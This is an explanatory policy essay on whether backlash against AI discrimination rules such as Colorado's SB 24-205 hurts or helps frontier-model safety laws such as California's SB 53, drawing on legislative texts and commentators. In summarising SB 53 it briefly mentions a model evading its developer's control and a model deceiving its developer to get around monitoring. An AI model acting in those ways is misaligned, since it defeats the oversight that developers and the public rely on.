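# Does backlash against AI harm rules hinder or help catastrophic-risk rules?

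## Two kinds of AI rule and the backlash against one of them

Since 2024, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written two kinds of law about artificial intelligence. A *harm-based rule* deals with harm that AI does now in ordinary use, chiefly discrimination when a company uses software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. A *catastrophic-risk rule* deals with mass-casualty or billion-dollar harm from the most capable AI models, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or slips out of its maker's control. Lawmakers have since repealed, vetoed, narrowed or postponed many of the harm-based rules, and observers disagree about whether that retreat hurts the prospects of catastrophic-risk rules, improves them or makes little difference.

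Much of the dispute is about who has to follow the rules. A *developer* is a company that builds an AI system or model, or substantially modifies one. A *deployer* is a company or public body, such as an employer, bank or hospital, that uses an AI system on people. For example, an employer that rejects applicants with the help of a résumé-screening tool is a deployer, and the tool's developer may be a software firm in another state.

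### A harm-based rule: Colorado's SB 24-205

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, making Colorado the first US state to put broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI, according to the National Law Review. The legislature set a start date of February 1, 2026. Colorado has since repealed the act, but the original text is still the clearest American example of a harm-based rule.

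Its subject is *algorithmic discrimination*, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines as any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact against people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition covers impact as well as treatment, a tool could fall under it even if no one meant to disadvantage a group.

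The main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. Such decisions covered eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. To be a "substantial factor", an AI output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the result, so an employer could not avoid the law by having a person make the final decision. The law did not cover calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters unless they made such a decision or were a substantial factor in one.

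Developers and deployers of high-risk systems both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Companies tend to worry about flexible standards like this one because they learn only afterwards whether they met them. The legislature therefore added a rebuttable presumption. If a company had carried out the act's specific duties, a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

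Suppose a Denver firm with 300 staff buys software that ranks job applicants. The developer would have had to give the firm a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations, an account of how it tested for discrimination, and instructions for human monitoring. It would also have had to post a statement on its website about the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

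The hiring firm had more duties. It needed a risk management program, with named processes and staff, that was reasonable in light of a recognized framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It had to complete an *impact assessment*, a written study of the system's risks, at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the tool's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, its input data and outputs, the performance measures, and the monitoring after launch. The firm had to keep these records for three years after it last used the tool. It also had to check every year that the tool was not discriminating.

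Before deciding on an application, the firm would have had to tell the applicant that it was using a high-risk AI system and what the system was for. If it rejected the applicant, it would have had to give the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed to the decision and what data the system used. It would also have had to let the applicant correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

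Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. A company had a defense if it found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessments and the website statement if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care and provide the notices. Insurers and banks counted as compliant if they were subject to comparable rules from their own regulators.

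The bill drew opposition from the start. The House passed it by 41 votes to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Polis signed it with reservations and, as the National Law Review reported, urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

### A catastrophic-risk rule: California's SB 53

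Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that SB 53 puts the burden on model developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whereas Colorado's law puts it on deployers. That is roughly right, though Colorado's law bound developers too. The laws differ more in the harm each legislature had in mind and in how many companies each law could reach.

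A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models, and lawmakers usually define the category by the computing power used in training. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes the first training run and the developer's later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on this smaller group.

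The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow in a way that Colorado's law is not. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
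- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. A biased hiring tool falls well outside this definition, however many people it wrongs.

The central duty is to write and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, the thresholds at which the company treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, its security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its handling of risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material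 change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state largely lets each developer decide the safety standard in its framework, but requires the developer to comply with it.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule.

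A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Covered incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test built to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

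The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use contracts to prevent these disclosures. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their report. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

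SB 53 is a *frontier transparency law*, meaning one that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but sets few limits on what they may build. It does not require a company to get a license before training or releasing a model, and outside audits are optional. Penalties for large developers run up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, groups New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53, though Illinois requires outside evaluation.

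### Both kinds in one law: the EU AI Act

American states have passed the two kinds of rule as separate statutes. The EU put both into its AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. (Its word for a developer is "provider".)

One track covers high-risk uses. The European Commission, which proposed the Act and helps enforce it, gives some examples close to Colorado's list, such as software that sorts résumés and credit scoring that can lead to someone being denied a loan. Its other examples go well beyond that list and include border control, policing and robot-assisted surgery. Developers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and examine their training data for bias. This last duty is the closest European equivalent to Colorado's concern with algorithmic discrimination.

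Deployers also have duties on this track. Under the original 2024 text, also reproduced in AGORA, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and send the result to a regulator.

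The other track covers models themselves, regardless of how they are later used. The Act calls the most capable ones *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. They may argue that their model is an exception. If it stays in the category, they must test it (including by attacking it to expose weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering.

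The EU's rules don't match California's exactly. The Act's definition of "systemic risk", as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, includes large-scale negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, as well as on public health and security. According to CSIS's comparison, the EU's rules cover a wider range of models, dangers and kinds of damage than any US state law in force or signed by June 2026. Still, these rules are the part of the Act that deals with catastrophic risk, and they have a separate timetable. The model duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, while EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

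### What counts as backlash

"Backlash" here means action by officials, companies or courts to undo or weaken harm-based rules. Its legal forms differ a good deal in how much they undo. A legislature can repeal a law, or a governor can veto a bill. A delay postpones a law's duties without removing any of them. Narrowing a law reduces what it requires or whom it covers. Opponents can also ask a court to block enforcement. Under *preemption*, federal law overrides or bars state law on the same subject, which could remove many states' rules at once.

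Different people drive the backlash in different places. In Washington the main force is the Trump administration, which sees regulation as an obstacle in a race with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended steering federal AI money away from states whose rules might get in the way. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal statute overriding state AI laws has to come from Congress, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for one. Since much of this campaign targets state AI laws in general, it can affect catastrophic-risk rules as well as harm-based ones.

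In both the states and Europe, some of the doubters have been the officials who approved the rules. Polis's signing letter shows this in the states. In Europe, the Parliament and Council amended their own law to postpone the high-risk duties. The amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives administrative reasons for the change, namely that technical standards and national authorities were late and the compliance burden was heavier than expected. The legislators may also have had reasons they didn't state.

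The backlash described here is against AI rules and is separate from public hostility to AI itself. Someone who resents AI because of a lost job, a fake video or a new data center nearby may want more rules for that reason. Both attitudes can exist in the same state at once and push its legislators in opposite directions.

### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- May 17, 2024: Polis signs Colorado's SB 24-205.
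- August 1, 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, after the final vote on May 21 that the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* records.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, an earlier and heavier California bill on frontier models. He then convenes an expert group to work out a policy for such models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts.
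- March 2025: Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoes HB 2094, a bill similar to Colorado's law.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- July 2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. Colorado postpones SB 24-205 to June 30, 2026.
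- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, one of more than a dozen California AI laws that Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counted by mid-October.
- November 19, 2025: The European Commission proposes the "AI Omnibus", which would delay and simplify parts of the AI Act.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act in New York.
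- 2026: Colorado repeals SB 24-205.
- March 2026: The White House issues its recommendations for a federal AI law with preemption.
- April to June 2026: Anthropic gives a restricted release to Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considers government review of such models before release and settles in June on a voluntary scheme.
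- July 2026: Illinois's SB 315 becomes law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The EU's AI Omnibus enters into force on July 27.
- August 2, 2026: The European Commission's AI Office gains the power to enforce the general-purpose model rules, with fines if necessary.
- December 2026: An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which lawmakers added through the Omnibus, takes effect.

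### Three positions

The *spillover claim* is that backlash against harm-based rules spreads to catastrophic-risk rules. On this account, a costly or unpopular discrimination law discredits AI regulation in general, so frontier safety laws lose support too.

The *substitution claim* is that lawmakers who retreat from harm-based rules pass frontier transparency laws instead. These laws are narrow and cheap, and let legislators show that the state is still doing something about AI.

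According to the *separate-causes view*, whether each kind of rule succeeds depends less on what happens to the other kind than on other factors, such as which companies must pay for it and what the newest models can do.

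## The argument that the backlash spreads to all AI regulation

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who writes about the politics of AI safety and wants catastrophic-risk rules to succeed, makes the clearest statement of the spillover claim. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (February 2025), he told advocates of such rules not to back the broad AI bills then before US state legislatures. If a large bill passes with an unpopular clause that drives a few start-ups away, and reporters write about it, "the 'safety movement' could be named as the culprit", even if safety advocates only cared about a different part of the bill. Opponents of the next big bill could then show legislators the old headlines. Leicht thought state laws of this kind would do little about the most dangerous AI, so safety advocates would take the blame and get almost nothing for it. He suggested they might even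 distance themselves from such laws in public.

This was a forecast, and Leicht gave no example of a frontier bill that had already failed this way. He was also worried about more than harm-based rules. His list of fights to avoid included another like the one over SB 1047, the California frontier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Other writers mostly imply the claim. Dean Ball, a libertarian-minded policy writer, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked Colorado-style bills at length in 2024 and 2025. They mainly objected that the bills would hurt business and innovation, and didn't argue that the bills would ruin the chances of good frontier safety laws. Because R Street and the business lobbies oppose a lot of AI regulation, their behavior is still useful evidence for testing the spillover claim.

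Four mechanisms could carry the damage from one kind of rule to the other.

### Aggrieved companies

A law on frontier models affects very few companies. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid harms of more than $500 million. Texas's HB 1709, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, applied the same "reasonable care" standard to AI models of any size. It covered developers, the cloud companies that distribute models, and any business that used AI in important decisions, unless the federal government classed the business as small.

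In January 2025 Ball described in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, what this would mean for an employer. The employer might use AI to draft a job description, advertise it on social media, block bots from the application form, filter the applications, extract details from résumés, schedule interviews and set the salary. On Ball's reading, the employer would have to write a separate impact assessment for each of these seven uses, and rewrite it every year and after every substantial change to the system. An employer that had never heard of the law could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million.

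That is a hostile reading. The bill covered an AI output only if it weighed more heavily in the decision than any other factor, and it's hard to see how interview scheduling would meet that test. But a company's lawyers would still have had to check every tool against it, and that kind of burden can turn firms against a law that may not even cover them.

Ball's concern grew as other states took up the idea. In Hyperdimensional in February 2025, he listed ten states where bills much like Colorado's were under consideration or expected. As a rough guide to the cost, he used an estimate from the Centre for European Policy Studies that the EU AI Act could raise a company's AI spending by as much as 17 percent, with 5 to 15 percent more typical. The estimate is for a different law and predates ChatGPT, so it is a weak guide to what an American bank or hospital would pay.

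If the mechanism works, ordinary companies should oppose AI regulation in general, and there is some sign of this. In June 2025 a coalition organized around the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Senate leaders in support of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules. The signatories included the Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and more than a hundred state and local business groups, including the Denver and Virginia chambers. Meatpackers don't train frontier models, but the moratorium they supported would also have suspended laws on those models. In another letter on an AI moratorium, U.S. Black Chambers (2025) complained of "confusing and expensive compliance burdens" on small businesses. Its examples included the EU AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions.

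It is less clear that harm-based rules turned these groups against AI regulation. Colorado's duties had not taken effect when the groups wrote, so their members were reacting to expected costs. Chambers of commerce also oppose many regulations even when no earlier law has provoked them.

### The worst law as a case against every law

The R Street Institute used Colorado's act to argue for preemption in the same month that Governor Polis signed it. Its *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* relied mainly on Polis's signing statement, in which he warned of "a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a federal approach that would override state rules. By August 2025, R Street's *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret* was calling the act a "cautionary tale" for other states. It concluded that states could regulate some uses of AI by their own residents, but that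 "they cannot dictate development for the entire country", a limit that would apply well beyond discrimination laws.

The next month Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, made the argument to a House subcommittee. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) cited Colorado's trouble with its law as a reason for Congress to act. His list of what Congress should preempt began with state rules on frontier labs and models, and later included the audits and impact assessments that Colorado-style bills require.

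Thierer's reasons for putting them first had little to do with Colorado, although its law helped him argue that Congress should step in. He argued that one state's frontier rules would affect the whole country, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to write them well. He also left room for federal transparency requirements.

A closer fit to the mechanism comes from two officials of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In November 2025 Crenshaw and Richards (2025) began with a study by the Common Sense Institute, which projected that SB 24-205 would cost Colorado 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber then used an economic model to apply the law's effects to the whole country, and arrived at a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP. (These figures look rough. The national loss is less than eight times Colorado's, although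 the US economy is about fifty times larger.)

Crenshaw and Richards then wrote that a bill on the New York governor's desk "aims to hamper AI investment". They did not name it, but it was probably the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed. The bill was aimed at a few large developers, but readers had only the Colorado numbers to judge it by, because Crenshaw and Richards did not estimate its cost. They ended by asking Congress to prevent "sweeping AI proposals like those in Colorado, California, and New York".

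Other opponents used Colorado in similar ways. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, cited the act's maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation and asked what small businesses would face if every state passed such a law. In R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, Thierer, Ball and the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff wrote almost entirely about discrimination bills, then called on Congress to "comprehensively preempt" state AI rules that affect interstate commerce and speech. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws also singled out Colorado's act as an example, according to LexBlog.

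So opponents do cite the worst law against the rest. Whether this persuades anyone who was not already opposed is harder to tell.

### Wary governors and legislators

A politician who has watched one AI law go wrong may hesitate over the next, whatever its subject. Polis looks like the best example, but he wanted federal preemption before Colorado's act ran into trouble. He asked Congress for it the day he signed the act, and within about a year he was supporting a federal pause on state AI laws in general, as a University of Denver article recounted. The law's troubles may have strengthened his view.

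Thierer quoted two more Democratic governors to the subcommittee. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". Hochul said different rules in different states were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Her remark is more relevant because she had yet to decide on the RAISE Act, which she signed three months later.

Glenn Youngkin, who vetoed Virginia's HB 2094, called the bill "burdensome" to industry, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Since the bill resembled Colorado's, the veto shows at most that doubts about one harm-based rule can hurt another, not that the backlash spreads to all AI regulation.

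Some Coloradans drew narrower lessons from their state's experience. Phil Weiser, the attorney general, called the act "problematic" and said that it needed fixing. But in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he opposed broad preemption until Congress had federal standards to replace state ones, even though he accepted that some state laws might be too burdensome. An opinion piece in The Colorado Sun (2026) presented Colorado's experience as a lesson for lawmakers nationwide, but praised California's AI regulations as the "gold standard".

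### Shared advocates and vocabulary

The fourth mechanism is guilt by association. If the same people campaign for both kinds of rule in the same language, a legislator who dislikes one kind may oppose the other without considering how they differ.

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes this happening in Europe. Safety advocates had pushed for the EU AI Act to include rules on general-purpose models. When the whole Act nearly failed, they ended up on the same side as a broad civil society coalition, whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. Leicht expected the association to last and to hurt them, because European governments were increasingly worried about competitiveness.

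Similarly, in California, the youth group Encode Justice, which co-sponsored SB 1047, recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024) that some of these actors dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk. The group, now called Encode, has kept up such alliances. In 2026 it joined a campaign against a federal preemption bill along with Public Citizen and Demand Progress, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another member of the coalition, held a press conference on preemption with union leaders, civil rights figures and child safety advocates.

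AI bills and laws also share vocabulary. SB 1047, HB 1709 and Colorado's act all use the phrase "reasonable care", but they apply it to quite different harms. Even specialists blur the line between regulating models and regulating their uses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has described Colorado's act as "model-level" regulation, although the law's main duties depended on how a company used a system.

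Shared sponsors are harder to find. Writing in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, Ball traced the discrimination bills to a working group of state legislators convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that describes itself as a neutral facilitator. Four members of the group's steering committee had written such bills, in Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas. Ball treated SB 1047 as a separate project.

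Legislators can also put both kinds of rule into one bill. Connecticut did so in 2026 with an act that regulates AI in employment decisions and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Arnold & Porter. Leicht had warned about such packages in autumn 2025, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He expected that if industry lobbyists could not defeat a popular bill, they would try to remove individual clauses, starting with the frontier clauses because few voters would miss them. He proposed a separate federal deal. Safety advocates would accept preemption of a fairly broad set of state AI laws in return for strong national rules on frontier models, and would leave out the usual language about current harms.

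Leicht still worried about guilt by association that September. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argued against building a mass movement and warned that anything called "AI safety" would "get tagged with a movement's worst excesses". But in the essay on preemption, he was mainly concerned that frontier safety would get lost among more popular causes, because he now expected public anger over jobs and child safety to make AI regulation more popular. That could also hurt frontier bills, but because the campaign for other AI rules was strong, not because of a backlash against it.

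### Ball's warning about rules on uses

Ball strongly disliked Colorado-style bills, but he worried that the defeat of a frontier bill could help harm-based rules, an effect in the opposite direction from the spillover claim. The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball welcomed the decision but warned that something worse might follow. Newsom had promised further regulation, and some disappointed supporters of the bill were talking about an alliance with unions and campaigners against disinformation. He thought that together they might get "use-based" rules, which apply to any business that does something important with AI.

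Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had supported SB 1047, reached much the same conclusion. He predicted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that opponents of the bill who now preferred regulating uses were "going to regret that". Timothy Lee thought regulators should focus on AI systems rather than the underlying models, but he shared some of the concern. He acknowledged in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* that rules on systems could easily turn out to be stricter.

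The timing only partly fits this argument. Polis had signed Colorado's act four months before the veto, and similar bills had already failed in Connecticut and Virginia. The Texas draft appeared soon after the veto, but it came from the same multistate effort.

Ball advised safety advocates against joining a broad anti-technology coalition because he regretted what it would do to their movement, which he considered broadly friendly to technology. His advice resembles the fourth mechanism, but his reason differs, as he thought the coalition might well succeed politically.

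In February 2025, Ball also predicted that preemption would become harder if many states passed Colorado-style laws, because members of Congress would be reluctant to take power away from the states they represent. This conflicts directly with the spillover claim, since it implies that a harm-based rule that remains law could help protect a frontier law in the same state.

### Would opponents have attacked frontier bills anyway?

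The main objection to the spillover claim is that opponents of frontier bills used Colorado's law as a pretext. They have their own reasons for opposing these bills and would have found another argument without it.

There is good evidence for this. R Street opposed SB 1047 on its merits in 2024 and welcomed the veto in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*. Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that, while the bill was pending, he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed that Congress preempt state rules on AI models. According to Lawfare (2025), they objected that a single state's view of the right trade-off on AI risk might not represent the country's. That objection applies to a frontier law no matter how well discrimination laws work.

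The SB 1047 fight also produced an organized opposition. Leicht observed that many critics kept campaigning against the bill even after its supporters made substantial concessions, and expected them to oppose the next frontier AI bill too. A year later, Leicht reported in *The Night Before Preemption* that the coalition had stayed together. Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by the technology industry, chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had advanced the RAISE Act, as its first target. According to Leicht, most observers considered that bill moderate. SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025).

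Supporters of the spillover claim can grant nearly all of this. The technology investors behind Leading the Future would have opposed AI regulation without Colorado's law, but the law might sway a state senator with no settled view on AI or a trade association for wholesalers. Committed opponents need such people to win, and harm-based rules gave them arguments that a frontier law could not. The Chamber of Commerce could describe a coffee shop burdened by rules on automated decisions, whereas a law on 10^26-operation training runs doesn't cover businesses like that. Polis's signing statement also let R Street quote a Democratic governor against a law he had signed.

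That reply is plausible, but it narrows the claim. Harm-based rules would then matter mainly in close fights, where a few undecided legislators or a cautious governor decide the outcome. None of these writers identifies a vote on a frontier bill that changed because of Colorado.

### What the claim predicts

If the backlash spreads, frontier bills should do worse in the states where harm-based rules caused the most anger. Colorado and Virginia are obvious places to look, along with Texas and Connecticut, where sponsors scaled back their bills after pushback. The states compared have to be similar, because a legislature may ignore frontier models simply because no AI companies are nearby. A frontier bill that failed before the local backlash began, as SB 1047 did in California, cannot have failed because of it. Counting vetoes could also miss part of the effect, since a wary legislator may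 never introduce a frontier bill.

If the claim is right, opponents should also attack both kinds of rule together, in the same bills, lawsuits and lobbying campaigns. Attacks on discrimination laws that left frontier laws alone would count against the claim more than joint attacks would count for it, because someone who opposes all state AI regulation on principle would attack both anyway. Better evidence for the claim would be if retailers, hospitals and landlords began lobbying against a frontier bill that doesn't apply to them, and cited what an earlier discrimination law had cost them.

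## The argument that lawmakers who retreat turn to frontier laws

The substitution and spillover claims both start with a legislature backing away from a broad AI bill, but they predict opposite results. Reporters and lobbyists who followed the 2026 state sessions describe something like substitution, though they say little about why a legislator would turn from a broad bill to a frontier law. Two older books on American politics and official estimates of what the rules cost help explain that choice.

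### The legislator's problem

A state senator might spend two years backing a Colorado-style bill, with constituents who are uneasy about AI and want the state to act. Then hospitals, banks and car dealers in the district learn that they would have to write impact assessments, and the governor hints at a veto. The bill is now too politically risky to support, but dropping it leaves the senator with nothing to show on an issue voters care about. The senator could instead back a frontier transparency law, which deals with AI, applies to a few famous companies that probably have no office in the district, and requires no paperwork from local employers.

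The political scientist David Mayhew gave a classic account of this kind of behavior in *Congress* (1974). He assumed that members of Congress work constantly to get reelected, and sorted this work into three activities. *Advertising* means spreading the member's name while saying little or nothing about issues. *Credit claiming* means acting so that people believe the member personally caused the government to do something they like. *Position taking* means publicly stating a judgment on something people care about, for instance by voting.

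Mayhew doubted that credit claiming, which seems to describe what the senator would be doing, works on large subjects. A member can take credit for a dam in the district, but if he claims to have passed a bill against inflation, "hardly anyone will believe him", because many others supported it and voters can't check who did the work. Mayhew made an exception for small, attentive audiences such as interest groups and newspapers, and AI safety groups would be one of those. Shared credit is also less of a problem for a governor, who signs a bill alone. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper on Congress, found that survey respondents reacted well to legislators' claims of credit, but that few such claims reach the public.

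Position taking fits most legislators better. Mayhew thought their safest strategy was usually to cling to positions they already held. A senator on record as wanting to regulate AI can keep that position by voting for a frontier law, whereas abandoning the subject would look like a reversal. But position taking doesn't require passing a law. Mayhew thought introducing a bill probably counted, so the senator could introduce a frontier bill and let it die in committee. The substitution claim therefore explains why frontier bills pass only if governors or legislative leaders want a finished law to point to.

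Murray Edelman, another American political scientist, explained why a weak law might satisfy them. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that regulatory statutes often reassure a large, unorganized public, while the organized groups they are supposed to restrain get most of what they want in practice. People stop watching after the law passes because they assume the government has dealt with the problem. This explains why a politician might settle for an empty frontier law, though it doesn't show that frontier laws are empty.

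### What each kind of rule costs

California offers the best comparison because it adopted both kinds of rule in 2025. On July 24, the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency approved rules on automated decisions, about two months before Newsom signed SB 53.

The automated-decision rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in a significant decision about someone. The business must give notice beforehand and explain on request how the system reached its result. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision. Colorado's original law imposed heavier duties, so a law like it would probably cost more than these rules do.

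The estimates for the automated-decision rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* and its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. The state's costs for SB 53 come from the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's floor vote. The best available description of how many companies SB 53 covers is a "small handful", from Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

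| | Automated-decision rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | 5,233 | a "small handful" |
| Cost to business over ten years | $447.7 million | no official figure |
| Average per business per year | about $8,600 | no official figure |
| Added cost to the state | $44,625 once, then $129,035 in ongoing costs | low millions of dollars a year for the emergency services office, plus smaller sums elsewhere |

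SB 53 probably covers fewer than 20 companies. Even if it covered 20, the automated-decision rules would reach about 260 times as many businesses. SB 53 would match those rules' total cost to business only if each of the 20 companies spent an extra $2.2 million a year. That is less than half of one percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold for the law's main duties. The result would be similar for New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

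The actual extra spending is probably well below $2.2 million, because SB 53 largely requires what the companies already do. In its letter of support, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. A developer can meet the transparency report requirement by putting the information in a model's system card, a document on its abilities and limits that many companies already publish. Transformer agreed that most of the companies shared such material, though "inconsistently".

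Legislators also made the bill less costly for companies as it moved through the legislature. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The automated-decision rules had also become cheaper. The privacy agency narrowed them after objections from industry and a letter from Newsom and some legislators, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. The estimated ten-year cost of the larger package that includes these rules fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Most of the remaining cost is for cybersecurity audits, and the automated-decision rules account for less than a tenth of it. That share excludes risk assessments, which the agency estimated separately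 at $621 million, and some of those are for automated decisions.

For the state's own budget, however, SB 53 costs more than the privacy agency's rules, because officials have to handle the reports it requires. An earlier version gave this work to the state's Department of Justice, which expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The privacy agency's much smaller figure covers only web forms, complaints and filings, and the agency already existed. A few million dollars a year is still very little for California. New York avoids even that, because its law charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering it, in a provision reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according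 to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) in Newsday.

For a politician, it matters more who complains. The California Chamber of Commerce attacked the automated-decision rules over jobs, saying the agency had admitted in its own analysis that "tens of thousands of Californians will be out of work" (CalChamber, 2025). The agency did project 92,000 lost jobs in 2028, but that figure covered the whole package of rules. It also expected 358,000 new jobs by 2037. Less than two months later, the Chamber and two technology trade groups wrote to legislators about SB 53. They asked for changes to the penalties, whistleblower rules and trade secret protections, and complained that the bill exempted small developers. None of the objections quoted in the California Legislature's analysis concerns jobs at ordinary employers.

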